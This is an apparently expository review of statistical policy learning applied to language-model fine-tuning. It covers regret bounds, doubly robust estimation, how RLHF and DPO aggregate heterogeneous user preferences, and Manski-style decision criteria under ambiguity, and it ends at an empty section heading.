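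The guarantee does not require a correct model of how people respond to treatment. A planner could instead fit a linear regression to the outcomes and treat everyone it predicts will benefit. This rule also treats people whose score passes a threshold, but Kitagawa and Tetenov note that if the regression has the wrong form, the rule may produce less welfare than the best rule of this kind, even with unlimited data. RLHF with a separate reward model resembles the regression approach because both are forms of as-if optimisation.

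Regret can also shrink faster than √(v/n) if few people have an expected benefit close to zero and the permitted set includes the policy that gives everyone the better treatment for their covariates. If nobody's expected benefit is close to zero, the rate approaches 1/n.

### Data from ordinary use

A developer may also have records of ordinary use, in which nobody randomised the answers and e(x) is unknown. The developer can estimate it, but Kitagawa and Tetenov's guarantee then generally weakens, because errors in e(x) feed into the estimated welfare. Athey and Wager restore the √(v/n) rate by using two models. One predicts the rating that a user with covariates x would give to the detailed answer, μ₁(x), and to the brief one, μ₀(x). The other predicts e(x). Together they give each user a *doubly robust* score,

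Γ_i = μ₁(X_i) − μ₀(X_i) + (D_i − e(X_i)) / [e(X_i)(1 − e(X_i))] × (Y_i − μ_D(X_i)),

where μ_D(X_i) is the predicted rating of the answer that the user actually saw. Suppose the predictions for a user are 0.6 for the detailed answer and 0.4 for the brief one, with a 25% chance of seeing the detailed answer. The user sees it and rates it 0.9. The predicted benefit is 0.2, the rating beats its prediction by 0.3, and this surprise gets a weight of 4, so the score is 0.2 + 4 × 0.3 = 1.4. No real benefit can be that large, but the average over many such users is close to the true average benefit. The developer then adopts the permitted policy for which the users who get the detailed answer have the highest total score.

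This score helps because the two models' errors affect the result mainly through their product. Even if each error shrinks only slightly faster than n^(−1/4), their product shrinks faster than 1/√n and doesn't affect the rate.

Opocher cautions that this guarantee differs in kind from Kitagawa and Tetenov's. It describes what happens as the sample grows and gives no worst-case limit at a fixed sample size. It also assumes that the recorded covariates explain why users saw different answers, or that the developer has an *instrument*, something that affects which answer users see but has no other effect on their ratings. If users who like detail asked for it and the records omit their requests, the detailed answer will look better for the average user than it is.

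### How large should the permitted set be?

A larger set of policies may contain a better one, but the planner needs more data to find it. Opocher's review describes a way to balance set size against the data available, which the econometricians Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan proposed and called *penalised welfare maximisation*. The planner arranges sets of policies from simple to complex, each containing the one before, and finds the policy with the highest estimated welfare in each. The planner then subtracts a penalty that rises with the set's complexity and chooses the policy with the highest result. One way to set the penalty is to find each set's best policy on part of the data and compare those policies on the rest. With K sets, regret is at most about √(v/n) plus √(log K/n), where v is the VC dimension of the set that contains the best policy, so not knowing in advance which set that is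 adds little regret.

*Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* (Ai, Wu and Zhang, 2026) uses cross-validation to choose among sets of allowed policies, with each part of the data serving in turn as the test sample. Each set has an estimation error and an *approximation error*, which is how far the set's best policy falls short of the best policy overall (the pooling loss is one example). The method's regret is at most the smallest sum of these two errors across the sets, plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. The paper warns that a planner who chooses a set this way and then retrains on all the data may lose this guarantee.

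A developer could try the same approach to choose the KL limit. The sets of allowed policies are nested, since every policy within a limit of 0.05 is also within a limit of 0.1. Ratings on held-out prompts could show when a looser limit stops helping. But if the model can't observe users' types, loosening the KL limit won't add a policy that responds to those types.

### A policy with no regret can still be bad

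Take the brief and detailed answers again, with a reference policy that gives each half the time and a KL limit τ of 0.1. A policy that gives the detailed answer with probability p has a KL divergence from this reference of

p log(2p) + (1 − p) log(2(1 − p)),

which reaches 0.1 when p is about 0.72. Average welfare is 0.40 + 0.20p, so this is the best permitted policy, with a welfare of about 0.544. (Kitagawa and Tetenov consider only rules that don't randomise, so the example borrows their benchmark but not their theorem.)

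| Benchmark | Its average welfare | Regret of the best KL-limited policy |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy within the KL limit | 0.544 | 0 |
| Best single policy | 0.60 | 0.056 |
| Each type's favourite answer | 0.72 | 0.176 |

A developer who finds this policy has zero regret as the bounds measure it. Yet compared with getting their favourite answer, each type 1 user loses 0.144 and each type 2 user loses 0.224. More data would not reduce either loss while the limit stays at 0.1.

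The gap can be much larger with a different reference policy. If the reference policy gives the detailed answer only 10% of the time, the same KL limit allows the developer to raise that to at most about 26%, and average welfare is 0.451. Type 2 users, who are 40% of the population, get about 0.31 on average, although their favourite answer would give them 0.90. Regret within the limit is still zero. With a limit of zero, the reference policy is the only permitted one, and the developer achieves zero regret without collecting any data. A small regret bound may therefore just mean that the limit left the developer few policies to choose from.

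Opocher suggests asking what the planner would do with unlimited resources. If a law would still forbid the other policies, the best permitted policy is the right benchmark. If the planner would use a policy from outside the set, regret should include the loss from excluding it. The KL limit mostly falls under the second case. A main reason for it is that the reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar answers, which is a problem of limited data, so 0.60 is a fairer benchmark than 0.544. Not knowing a user's type may fall under the first case if the reason is privacy, but not if the developer never asked.

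### Applying the methods to language models

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, adapt the doubly robust score to comparison data. The reference policy takes the place of e(x), because it determines how likely people were to see each response. A preference model g, which predicts which of two responses people will choose, takes the place of the predicted ratings. Their method, DRPO, estimates how often a new policy's responses would beat the reference policy's and maximises this estimate minus a KL penalty. They prove that its shortfall from the best policy in the class is of order

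λ + √(v/n) + v/n + (error in the reference policy) × (error in g).

This result doesn't require preferences to follow the Bradley–Terry model. When they do, the bound for RLHF with a separate reward model includes the reward model's full error, and the bound for DPO includes the reference policy's full error.

DRPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat those of seven rival methods in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. The results were less clear for dialogue, where DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model beat standard RLHF 57% of the time and was about level with DPO.

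The theorem assumes a form of overlap in which no policy in the class makes any response more than a fixed number of times as likely as the reference policy does. A KL limit doesn't ensure this. With τ at 0.1, a policy can raise a response's probability ten-thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a hundred. A few comparisons involving that response could then dominate the estimate. In practice, Xu and colleagues cap these probability ratios.

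DRPO also cannot represent differences between users. Its preference model takes a prompt and two responses but no information about who is choosing, so in a mixed population it can only learn what share of people prefer each response. If all users in our example reliably chose their favourite, the brief answer would win 60% of comparisons. With enough data and a small enough penalty, DRPO would then almost always give the brief answer, which has the lower average welfare, even if its preference model and reference policy were exactly right.

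*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes one reward function for everyone, but allows the developer's model of it to be wrong. Its method, VRPO, relies on the developer knowing the reference policy, which can generate any number of extra response pairs that no person has judged. A second, more flexible preference model predicts which response people would choose in each pair, and these predictions make the main model's estimates less noisy. In tests on Anthropic's dialogue data, a GPT model preferred VRPO's responses to those of rival methods in 53% to 98% of comparisons, and to DPO's in about 80%.

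Ye and colleagues divide a policy's expected shortfall into a part due to using the wrong model and a part due to estimation. VRPO reduces only the estimation part, so if the model is wrong because users disagree, the resulting loss remains. The experiments can't show how large that loss is, because both papers score their methods mainly by how often a single automated judge prefers the responses. That score doesn't show whether some kinds of user are worse off.

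In *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026) use numerical outcomes instead of comparisons. They argue that overlap is implausible for whole texts, because a system produces only a tiny fraction of the possible texts in any context. Their method, PolicyLift, sorts past texts into a few *codes*, which represent broad strategies, and learns which code works best in each context. The developer then samples texts from the original system until one has the chosen code.

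This turns text generation back into a choice among a few treatments, each with plenty of data. The developer excludes codes that the original system rarely produces. If every remaining code has a probability of at least 5%, finding a match takes at most 20 draws on average, and no text becomes more than 20 times as likely as before. If the developer keeps sampling until a match appears, the deployed system achieves exactly the same welfare as the policy over codes.

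PolicyLift raised the average outcome from 0.103 to 0.236 on a public benchmark of personalised text about films. A simulator trained on real users' responses generated the outcomes. Assigning texts to codes at random produced a gain of only 0.012, so most of the improvement came from learning useful codes. PolicyLift can respond to any user traits recorded in the context, but it can't choose the better of two texts with the same code.

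### Do the bounds mean anything for large networks?

Xu and colleagues assume that v, a version of the VC dimension for functions with numerical values, is finite, but they don't estimate it for a language model. For a linear score, v equals the number of adjustable weights, including the threshold. If the same were true of a network with eight billion weights, √(v/n) would be about 89 with a million comparisons, while regret can't exceed 1. Even if v were a thousand times smaller, √(v/n) would be 2.8, and the bound would still rule nothing out. VC theory therefore gives no reason to expect fine-tuned models to generalise well, but they may still do so because real prompts and preferences are far more regular than the worst cases the bound allows for.

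The bounds become useful when the developer chooses from a short list. Schweisthal and colleagues' bound depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, not on the VC dimension. A developer can use the same idea after training. Suppose that for each of twenty fine-tuned models, 10,000 randomly chosen users rate a response between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, there is at least a 95% chance that the model with the highest average rating is within 0.04 of the best of the twenty, however large the networks are. But if all twenty ignore differences between users, even the best may serve many users badly. The calculation also requires ratings, and preference data contain only choices.

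## Can pairwise comparisons show which policy is best on average?

A developer who has users' ratings of two answers can serve the one with the higher average. Comparisons show only how often people choose one answer over the other. When users differ, the answer that wins most comparisons may give lower average welfare. Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve this problem, because populations with different best policies can make the same choices.

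### Different populations, the same win rate

In the example of the brief and the detailed answer, type 1 users (60% of the population) prefer the brief answer by 0.2 and type 2 users prefer the detailed one by 0.8. The detailed answer is therefore better by 0.20 on average. Suppose that choice sharpness is 10 instead of 5. A type 1 user then picks the brief answer with probability σ(2) = 0.881, and a type 2 user with probability σ(−8) = 0.0003. Overall, the brief answer wins

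0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.0003 = 0.529

of comparisons, or 52.9%.

In a uniform population where everybody prefers the brief answer by about 0.011, with the same choice sharpness, the brief answer again wins 52.9% of comparisons. If every comparison comes from a different anonymous user, the developer cannot tell the two populations apart, even with unlimited data and a known β. Yet the detailed answer is the best policy for the mixed population, and the brief answer is best for the uniform one.

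This happens because σ flattens out as it nears 0 or 1. If choice probability rose in a straight line with the utility difference, the win rate would depend only on the average difference. A type 1 user's preference of 0.2 moves their choice probability 38 percentage points away from an even split. A type 2 user's preference is four times as strong but moves it only 50 points, the most it can move.

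The problem is smaller when labellers choose less reliably, because σ is almost straight near zero. In this example, with a choice sharpness β of 5, the brief answer wins only 45% of comparisons, so the majority favours the better answer. The brief answer wins a majority once β reaches about 8.

Shirali and colleagues prove that if there are at least two answers and two types of user, no method can learn from anonymous comparisons how the answers rank by average utility. The proof covers any continuous choice model, including Bradley–Terry. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell had already proved a version for people who always choose the answer they like better. These theorems place no restrictions on users' utilities, so a developer who is willing to assume more about those utilities can sometimes learn more.

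### What the standard reward model learns

When a developer fits one reward function to a mixed population, the best fit has a simple property. For each answer, the model's predicted win rate against the rivals in the data equals the observed win rate. Since the predicted win rate rises with the reward, the answers with the highest observed win rates get the highest rewards. This ranking is the *Borda count*, named after a voting rule:

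B(y) = Σ D(y′) × P(a random user prefers y to y′),

where the sum runs over all responses y′ and D(y′) is how often y′ appears as the rival. Siththaranjan and colleagues found this connection, and Shirali and colleagues show that DPO has it too: with enough data, the responses whose probability DPO raises most are those with the highest Borda counts.

With only two answers, the Borda count favours whichever wins the majority of comparisons, which is the brief one in our example. Suppose the reference policy gives each answer half the time and λ is 0.1 on the utility scale. Training then lowers the probability of the detailed answer to 47%, and average welfare falls from 0.500 to 0.494. A weaker penalty would reduce welfare further, since the policy would move closer to always giving the brief answer.

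Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the same bias as unequal weighting of users. They represent each user's tastes as a list of weights on features of a response. If the feature differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the standard method recovers an average of users' tastes, weighted by the variance of each user's choices. People who waver therefore count most, and people with very strong preferences hardly count. In one of their examples, 70% of users gain 1 from an option and 30% lose M, and standard training favours the option however large M is.

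The Borda count also depends on which responses the developer happened to sample. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types and three responses:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average utility, and DPO ranks it first if response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses. If response 3 makes up 4%, DPO ranks response 1 first, even though users' utilities are the same. Responses 1 and 2 beat each other almost equally often, but response 1 beats response 3 in 57% of comparisons and response 2 beats it in only 52%, so a slightly larger share of comparisons with response 3 is enough to reverse the order. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not correct the ranking. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison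 Data?* finds that how fast a model learns also depends partly on how well the sampled comparisons connect different responses.

Shirali and colleagues give another example, about summary length. A third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value a short summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a long one at 0. The rest value a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Short and long summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against each of the other lengths. DPO therefore favours medium summaries even though they have the lowest average value.

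Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 participants how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The four answers ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They used a standard choice model to estimate each answer's utility to Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility, but the Borda count ranked the third answer first, although it was only the second or third preference of each group. A modest change in how often each answer appeared as a rival also changed which answer ranked first.

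Across 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys, changing the mix of rival answers could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top-ranked answer for 136. Real groups therefore disagree in ways that can make the Borda count misleading. However, this analysis used inferred utilities for survey answers rather than comparisons of chatbot responses, so we can't tell from it how often the problem occurs in fine-tuning.

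### Asking the same person twice

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) studies what developers can learn from disagreement. An even split between two answers could mean that half the population firmly prefers each answer, that everyone is unsure and chooses differently from occasion to occasion, or that nobody has a preference but the interface forces them to pick. Anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases.

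Two changes to the interface can help explain why people's answers differ. A "no preference" button shows how many people have no preference between the two options. The developer can also show the same person the same pair twice to separate lasting disagreement from indecision. If indecision explains all the disagreement, one person's two answers will differ as often as answers from two different people. If answers from different people differ more often, the gap measures lasting disagreement.

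In the uniform population, a person asked twice changes their answer 49.8% of the time, compared with 12.6% in the mixed population. Thirty people asked twice would usually be enough to tell which population the developer has. But repeating the question doesn't show which answer is better on average. A third population, which we can call the reversed one, gives the same results as the mixed population on both measures:

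| Population | Prefer brief | Prefer detailed | Brief wins | Same person changes answer | Better on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100%, by 0.011 | None | 52.9% | 49.8% | Brief, by 0.011 |
| Mixed | 60%, by 0.20 | 40%, by 0.80 | 52.9% | 12.6% | Detailed, by 0.20 |
| Reversed | 46%, by 0.55 | 54%, by 0.19 | 52.9% | 12.6% | Brief, by 0.15 |

Two choices per person are enough to show that people disagree, but not which side cares more. Enough repeats would show this, because under the Bradley–Terry model people choose more consistently when their preference is stronger. But a type 2 user, whose preference is 0.8, picks the detailed answer 99.97% of the time, and would still pick it 99.75% of the time if the preference were 0.6. Telling these two strengths apart would take hundreds of repeats per person.

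Shirali and colleagues approximately correct DPO using two choices from each person. They train a model on pairs of comparisons by the same labeller, on the same or different prompts, to estimate how much the difference in utility between two responses varies between users. They then add a term for this variance to DPO's formula for the probability of a choice. In a simulation with three types of user whose favourite responses were evenly spaced, ordinary DPO favoured the response that the middle type liked best, while the corrected version favoured those that the other two types liked best, which had higher average utility.

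The correction works well if disagreement is mild compared with the noise in people's choices. In our example, with a choice sharpness of 2, the brief answer wins 42.6% of comparisons. DPO's formula, given the true average difference, predicts 40.1%, and the corrected formula predicts 42.4%. But with a choice sharpness of 10, the corrected formula predicts a win rate of 108%.

This method only requires the developer to record which comparisons came from the same labeller. Repeating identical questions requires twice as many labels, and it works only if people judge afresh each time. If they remember their first answer and stick to it, indecision will look like lasting disagreement.

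### A panel for every comparison

Richer data do identify the average. Suppose that all user types are equally common and that a panel with one user of each type judges each pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a person picks answer a over answer b are exp(β × utility difference). When a panel is unanimous, the odds that it picked a are the product of its members' individual odds, which is exp(β × the sum of their utility differences). These odds depend only on the average difference and the size of the panel. Shirali and colleagues therefore apply DPO only to the choices of unanimous panels and prove that, with enough data, it finds the policy with the best balance of average utility and KL penalty.

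The drawback is that this method wastes most labels. In our example, a panel of three type 1 users and two type 2 users matches the population. Unanimous panels choose the detailed answer about 22,000 times as often as the brief one, but only about one panel in 590 is unanimous, so the developer would need nearly 3,000 labels to get one usable example.

Shirali and colleagues prove that if there are more than three types, any loss function that trains the policy directly on such panels and reliably finds the best policy must ignore every panel whose members disagree. They call this a tension between *consistency*, which means reaching the right answer with unlimited data, and *sample efficiency*. To get both, the developer can train a separate reward model for each type, average the rewards, use the average to relabel the comparisons, and then run DPO. This uses all the data but takes more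 training and storage.

The unanimous-panel method was tested by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on dialogue data relabelled by three simulated types of user, who liked long, short or medium-length text. The method's reward model agreed with the true average in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for standard training. For DPO, the method raised agreement from 67.4% to 71.7%. The simulated users relabelled each pair until they agreed, which is easy in a simulation but would be very expensive with people.

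All of these panel methods require the developer to know each labeller's type. The unanimous-panel method also depends on the exact shape of the Bradley–Terry curve, because with a different curve the odds among unanimous panels would not depend only on the average difference.

### Choosing the best of three

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) proposes showing people three responses instead of two. It assumes that a user's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, with weights that vary between users.

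Suppose that responses differ only in length, and that half of users like length as much as the other half dislike it. Users will then split evenly between any two responses, just as they would if nobody cared about length. If they choose among a short, a medium and a long response instead, indifferent users will pick the medium one a third of the time, but almost nobody will pick it if the two halves have strong tastes. So asking each person to choose once among three responses can reveal a division that no number of anonymous pairwise choices would show.

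Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a 2012 theorem by the econometricians Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari. If the responses vary enough and the number of users is unlimited, having each user choose once among three responses identifies the whole distribution of feature weights, and therefore the average. The theorem requires the features to capture everything people care about. It also assumes that each person chooses among three responses by the same logit formula as between two, so the result may not hold if seeing a third response changes how people compare the other two.

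Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove a similar result for the *correlated probit*, a model in which users' utilities for the responses follow a joint normal distribution. Pairwise comparisons are consistent with infinitely many combinations of means and correlations, while best-of-three choices determine both, apart from the scale's zero point and unit. The number of choices needed grows with the square of the number of responses, and no method can do much better. But their bound also contains a factor of γ^(−24), where γ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three responses. Three responses have six possible rankings, so γ is at most 1/6 and this factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸. A developer therefore can't use the bound to decide how many choices to collect.

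Under the probit model, a developer who must serve one answer to everybody can find the best one from pairwise comparisons without knowing the correlations, because whichever of two responses wins most comparisons also has the higher average utility. For example, every model that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues fitted to sushi preferences chose fatty tuna for a menu with one item. For a menu with two, a model that ignores correlations chose two kinds of tuna, while the probit fitted to best-of-three choices replaced one of them with sea urchin, which people tend to love or hate.

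Their tests on jokes, films and sushi also suggest modest gains. Using best-of-three data instead of pairs usually improved the probit's predictions by one to four percentage points. But a simple logit without correlations did about as well as the probit on all but one dataset, where the probit was two points better.

A three-way choice requires the labeller to read another response. The estimated average can still be wrong if tastes don't follow the assumed distribution. Our mixed population has two separate types instead of normally distributed tastes, and a probit fitted to its pairwise comparisons would give the brief answer the higher average.

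### Comparing answers that are nearly the same

If utilities are linear in known features, pairwise comparisons can reveal the average taste without a third response. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that pairwise comparisons can be insufficient to identify how people differ, but their proof uses populations in which opposite tastes cancel out, so the average taste is zero in all of them. The proof therefore doesn't show that these comparisons fail to reveal the average. Aouad and colleagues cite Fox and his co-authors for the result that pairwise choices identify the direction of the average taste, provided that some responses differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

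This is because σ is almost linear near zero. Suppose the developer can write answers anywhere between the brief and the detailed one, and every user's utility changes linearly between them. Two answers a tenth of the full distance apart differ in utility by 0.02 for type 1 users and by 0.08 for type 2 users. With a choice sharpness of 10, the more detailed answer wins 54.6% of comparisons, so the comparisons correctly favour more detail. About 500 comparisons would be enough to detect this majority.

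The method uses the same kind of data, but with pairs of more similar answers. However, the straight line is a strong assumption. A user might like a little extra detail but hate a large amount. Comparisons between similar answers would then show that adding a little detail is an improvement, but not that the fully detailed answer is.

### Trusting the majority

Aouad and colleagues' own method, the *sign estimator*, keeps existing pairwise data and changes only how the developer fits the reward model. It assumes that users' utilities are symmetric around the average, so for every user who likes a response more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. Two responses with equal average utility then each win exactly 50% of the time, and a response with a higher average wins more than 50%. So in each pair, the response most people choose is better on average, although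 the size of the majority still doesn't show by how much.

Standard training fits the reward function to the size of every majority, which distorts the estimate when users differ. The sign estimator instead picks the reward function that predicts the winner in as many recorded choices as possible. With linear utilities, its error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3) for n recorded choices, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. Finding the exact optimum is computationally hard in general, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation that they gradually sharpen during training.

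The sign estimator was tested on 200 simulated people. For each one, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini received a summary of a real person's survey answers and estimated how likely that person was to prefer each response in 43,834 pairs. The estimator's ranking disagreed with the average utility of the simulated people in 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for standard training. The estimator also did better than a method that tracks individual labellers and sorts them into groups. The simulated population was not symmetric, so the estimator can tolerate some departure from its assumption of symmetry. However, two simulated people differed on average by only about ten percentage points in how likely they were to prefer a response, and real users may disagree more.

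Our mixed population is far from symmetric, because the minority cares four times as much as the majority. The sign estimator would choose the brief answer for this population, as standard training does. The developer could not detect the asymmetry from pairwise data, because the uniform population is symmetric and produces the same win rate. Symmetry is least plausible when a response mildly pleases many people and seriously harms a few.

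### Timing the choice

People usually choose faster when they prefer one option more strongly. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to recover the average preference from anonymous comparisons, even if each person makes only one.

They rely on the *drift-diffusion model*, which psychologists use for both choices and response times. A person accumulates noisy evidence about which of two answers is better. The running total drifts towards the better answer at a speed v equal to the utility difference, and the person chooses when the total reaches a threshold, either b or −b. The probability of choosing the better answer is σ(2bv), so the choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2b.

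With β = 10, b is 5. In the mixed population, people who choose the brief answer take 19 units of time on average, and people who choose the detailed one take 8. In the reversed population, these averages are 10 and 19. In the uniform population, both are 25. Average response times therefore distinguish the three populations, although their win rates are the same.

To estimate the average utility difference, Echenique and colleagues score each choice +1 or −1, multiply it by a weight that depends on the response time t, and average the results. The weight is approximately b/t − 1/b for quick decisions and falls towards zero for slow ones. If b is 5, a choice made after 6.25 units gets a weight of 0.60 and one made after 25 units gets 0.03. They prove that this estimator is *unbiased*, meaning its expected value equals the true average difference, whatever the distribution of preferences.

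The weights depend on b, which the developer doesn't know. If every labeller has the same threshold, the developer can estimate it from the fastest choices in the data, and the estimated average then approaches the true average as the sample grows. With linear utilities, the method extends to many different responses.

The shared threshold is the weakest assumption. If thresholds vary, the estimate of b approaches the lowest one in the population, and the method understates the preferences of more careful labellers. In a large enough sample, even a few people who click almost at once without reading could determine the estimate used for everyone. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating b separately for groups that the developer can observe, such as labellers who use the same interface, but this doesn't help if thresholds differ within a group.

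Reading time also complicates the method, which can subtract a delay that is the same for every choice but not one that varies unpredictably between people. Chatbot responses can take minutes to read, and a labeller who stops to answer the phone would look almost indifferent between the responses. Echenique and colleagues suggest adding a feature to the linear model to account for longer responses being harder to compare.

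Their test on real data used 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They first estimated each person's tastes separately and averaged them, then tried to recover this average from anonymous choices. With 5,000 choices, their estimate's direction was off by about 4 degrees, compared with 6 or 7 degrees for the standard method. Both errors are small, and choosing between sums of money involves far less reading than comparing two chatbot responses. Response times take almost no effort to record, but standard preference datasets for language models don't yet include them.

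## How should a developer choose when the data leave the best policy open?

A developer who knows only that the brief answer wins 52.9% of comparisons must still choose a policy. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski separates two reasons why a planner may not know the best option. Statistical imprecision arises because the planner sees only a sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows, while identification problems remain however large the sample is. Increasing the sample from 1,000 comparisons to 100,000 cuts the standard error of the win rate from 1.6 percentage points to 0.16, but the developer still can't tell how strongly people on each side feel.

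Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, says a planner faces *ambiguity* when identification problems keep the planner from knowing which option is best. He borrowed the term from Daniel Ellsberg, who was concerned with uncertainty that people may not be able to express as probabilities.

### How much does a win rate leave open?

The *identified set* is the set of values that remain possible even with unlimited data. Manski doesn't apply this idea to comparisons of chatbot answers, so the figures below are illustrative calculations from the running example. They assume that users follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known choice sharpness of 10 and that utilities lie between 0 and 1.

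To find the largest possible average advantage for the brief answer, suppose some users are enthusiasts, who get 1 from the brief answer and 0 from the detailed one. They choose the brief answer almost every time. Everyone else must prefer the detailed answer, or the brief one would win too often. If their preference is weak, they still pick the brief answer fairly often, so fewer users can be enthusiasts, but a strong preference lowers the average advantage.

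| Others prefer detailed by | Others pick brief | Share of enthusiasts | Average advantage of brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 36% | 0.29 |
| 0.244 | 8% | 49% | 0.363 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 53% | 0.29 |

The brief answer's average advantage is at most 0.363, and adding more types of user cannot raise that limit. Its minimum is −0.285, which occurs when 43% of users get 1 from the detailed answer and 0 from the brief one, and the rest prefer the brief answer by 0.244. In this case, the brief answer again wins 52.9% of comparisons. The data would show which answer is better on average only if one of them won more than about 74% of comparisons.

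A developer can narrow the range with other data or with assumptions. Asking each person the same question twice helps little. If people change their answer 12.6% of the time, as in the mixed population, the range is still −0.280 to 0.354. Assuming that nobody prefers either answer by more than 0.3 narrows it to between −0.020 and 0.053. But that assumption is false in the mixed population, where the true figure is −0.20, outside that range. Stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions that deserve less trust, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility."

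Some assumptions are easier to defend. In Manski's example, trials of a drug usually test only a few doses, but doctors often find it credible that a higher dose controls the disease better and causes more side effects. That assumption limits what could happen at untested doses, and a computer can find the limits by linear programming. The bounds on the brief answer's advantage come from the same kind of calculation, because the win rate and the average advantage are both sums weighted by the shares of different users.

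### Probabilities or worst cases?

Decision theorists have proposed several criteria for choosing under ambiguity. Manski observed in his 2005 book that they had reached no consensus and perhaps never would.

A Bayesian planner assigns a probability to each state of the world and maximises expected welfare. This uses everything the planner believes and normally gives a definite choice. Suppose the developer thinks the uniform, mixed and reversed populations from the last section are equally likely. The brief answer's average advantage is 0.011 in the uniform population, −0.20 in the mixed one and 0.15 in the reversed one, so the detailed answer is ahead by 0.013 in expectation, and the developer always serves it. If the developer instead gives the reversed population a probability of 40% and the others 30% each, the brief answer is ahead by about 0.004, and the developer always serves the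 brief answer.

More data would normally make such differences in prior belief matter less, but more anonymous comparisons can't do so here because all three populations would produce the same win rate. The probability assigned to each population stays the same however many comparisons the developer collects.

Treating all the states as equally likely doesn't avoid the problem, because the result depends on how the developer lists them. If we split the reversed population into two versions that differ only in some irrelevant way, there are four equally likely states, and the brief answer is ahead by 0.028. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) illustrates this with an investor who changes investments on learning that there is no life on Mars, a fact that has no effect on the returns.

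Some Bayesians recommend a standard default prior, but Manski replies that they don't agree on which one. His objection is weaker when the developer has evidence about the strength of preferences, perhaps from a survey that asked for ratings. That evidence can justify a prior, and ignoring it would discard useful information.

A planner using *maximin welfare* chooses the policy whose lowest possible welfare is highest. This requires no probabilities, and Abraham Wald thought this kind of rule reasonable when a planner has no prior. The rule also uses only the order of outcomes, so stretching or compressing the welfare scale doesn't change the choice.

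In the example, every policy does worst in a population where the answers are almost worthless to everyone. The win rate implies only that the brief answer is worth at least 0.011 on average, while the detailed one might be worth nothing. A developer who follows maximin therefore always serves the brief answer, securing a gain of 0.011 but ignoring a possible loss of 0.285.

Leonard Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" and complained that it could make evidence irrelevant. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) prove a version of his complaint in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*. In a broad class of problems, a planner who compares a new policy with the status quo can satisfy maximin by keeping the status quo regardless of the data. Maximin's guaranteed minimum is still a good reason to use it when an answer might do serious harm, as in a medical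 emergency, but it is a poor reason to use maximin to choose how long an answer should be.

### Minimax regret and the case for a mixture

Minimax regret is also a worst-case criterion, but a state in which both answers are nearly worthless has little influence on it, because regret is small there whichever answer is chosen. Manski's main argument for the criterion is that, in every possible state, a policy with small maximum regret does nearly as well as the best policy for that state.

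With two options, the rule is simple. Suppose the first option's average advantage lies between L, which is below zero, and U, which is above it. The planner gives the first option to a share s of people. If that option is better, the regret against the best single policy is at most (1 − s)U, from the people who didn't get it. If it is worse, the regret is at most s × (−L), from the people who did. Raising s lowers one of these limits and raises the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This gives

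s = U/(U − L),

and a maximum regret of −UL/(U − L).

For the brief answer, s is 0.363/(0.363 + 0.285), or 56%.

| Policy | Regret if brief is better by 0.363 | Regret if detailed is better by 0.285 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always brief | 0 | 0.285 | 0.285 |
| Always detailed | 0.363 | 0 | 0.363 |
| Brief 56% of the time | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The mixture has a little over half the maximum regret of the better pure policy, but it doesn't identify the better answer. In the mixed population, where the detailed answer is better by 0.20, the mixture has a regret of 0.11 and an average welfare of 0.49. Always serving the detailed answer would give an average welfare of 0.60, but the developer would need to know more than the win rate to choose it with confidence.

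*Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) gives a starker example. A new disease will kill everyone in a community who doesn't get the right treatment. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency can give everyone the same treatment, so that all live or all die, or give each treatment to half the community and save exactly half. Manski thinks a reasonable person could argue for either choice, but the minimax-regret criterion selects the even split.

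He compares this with an investor who holds both shares and bonds. But a Bayesian investor diversifies only if they are risk-averse, while a minimax-regret planner mixes treatments even when welfare is simply the population average.

### Can an unused answer change the choice?

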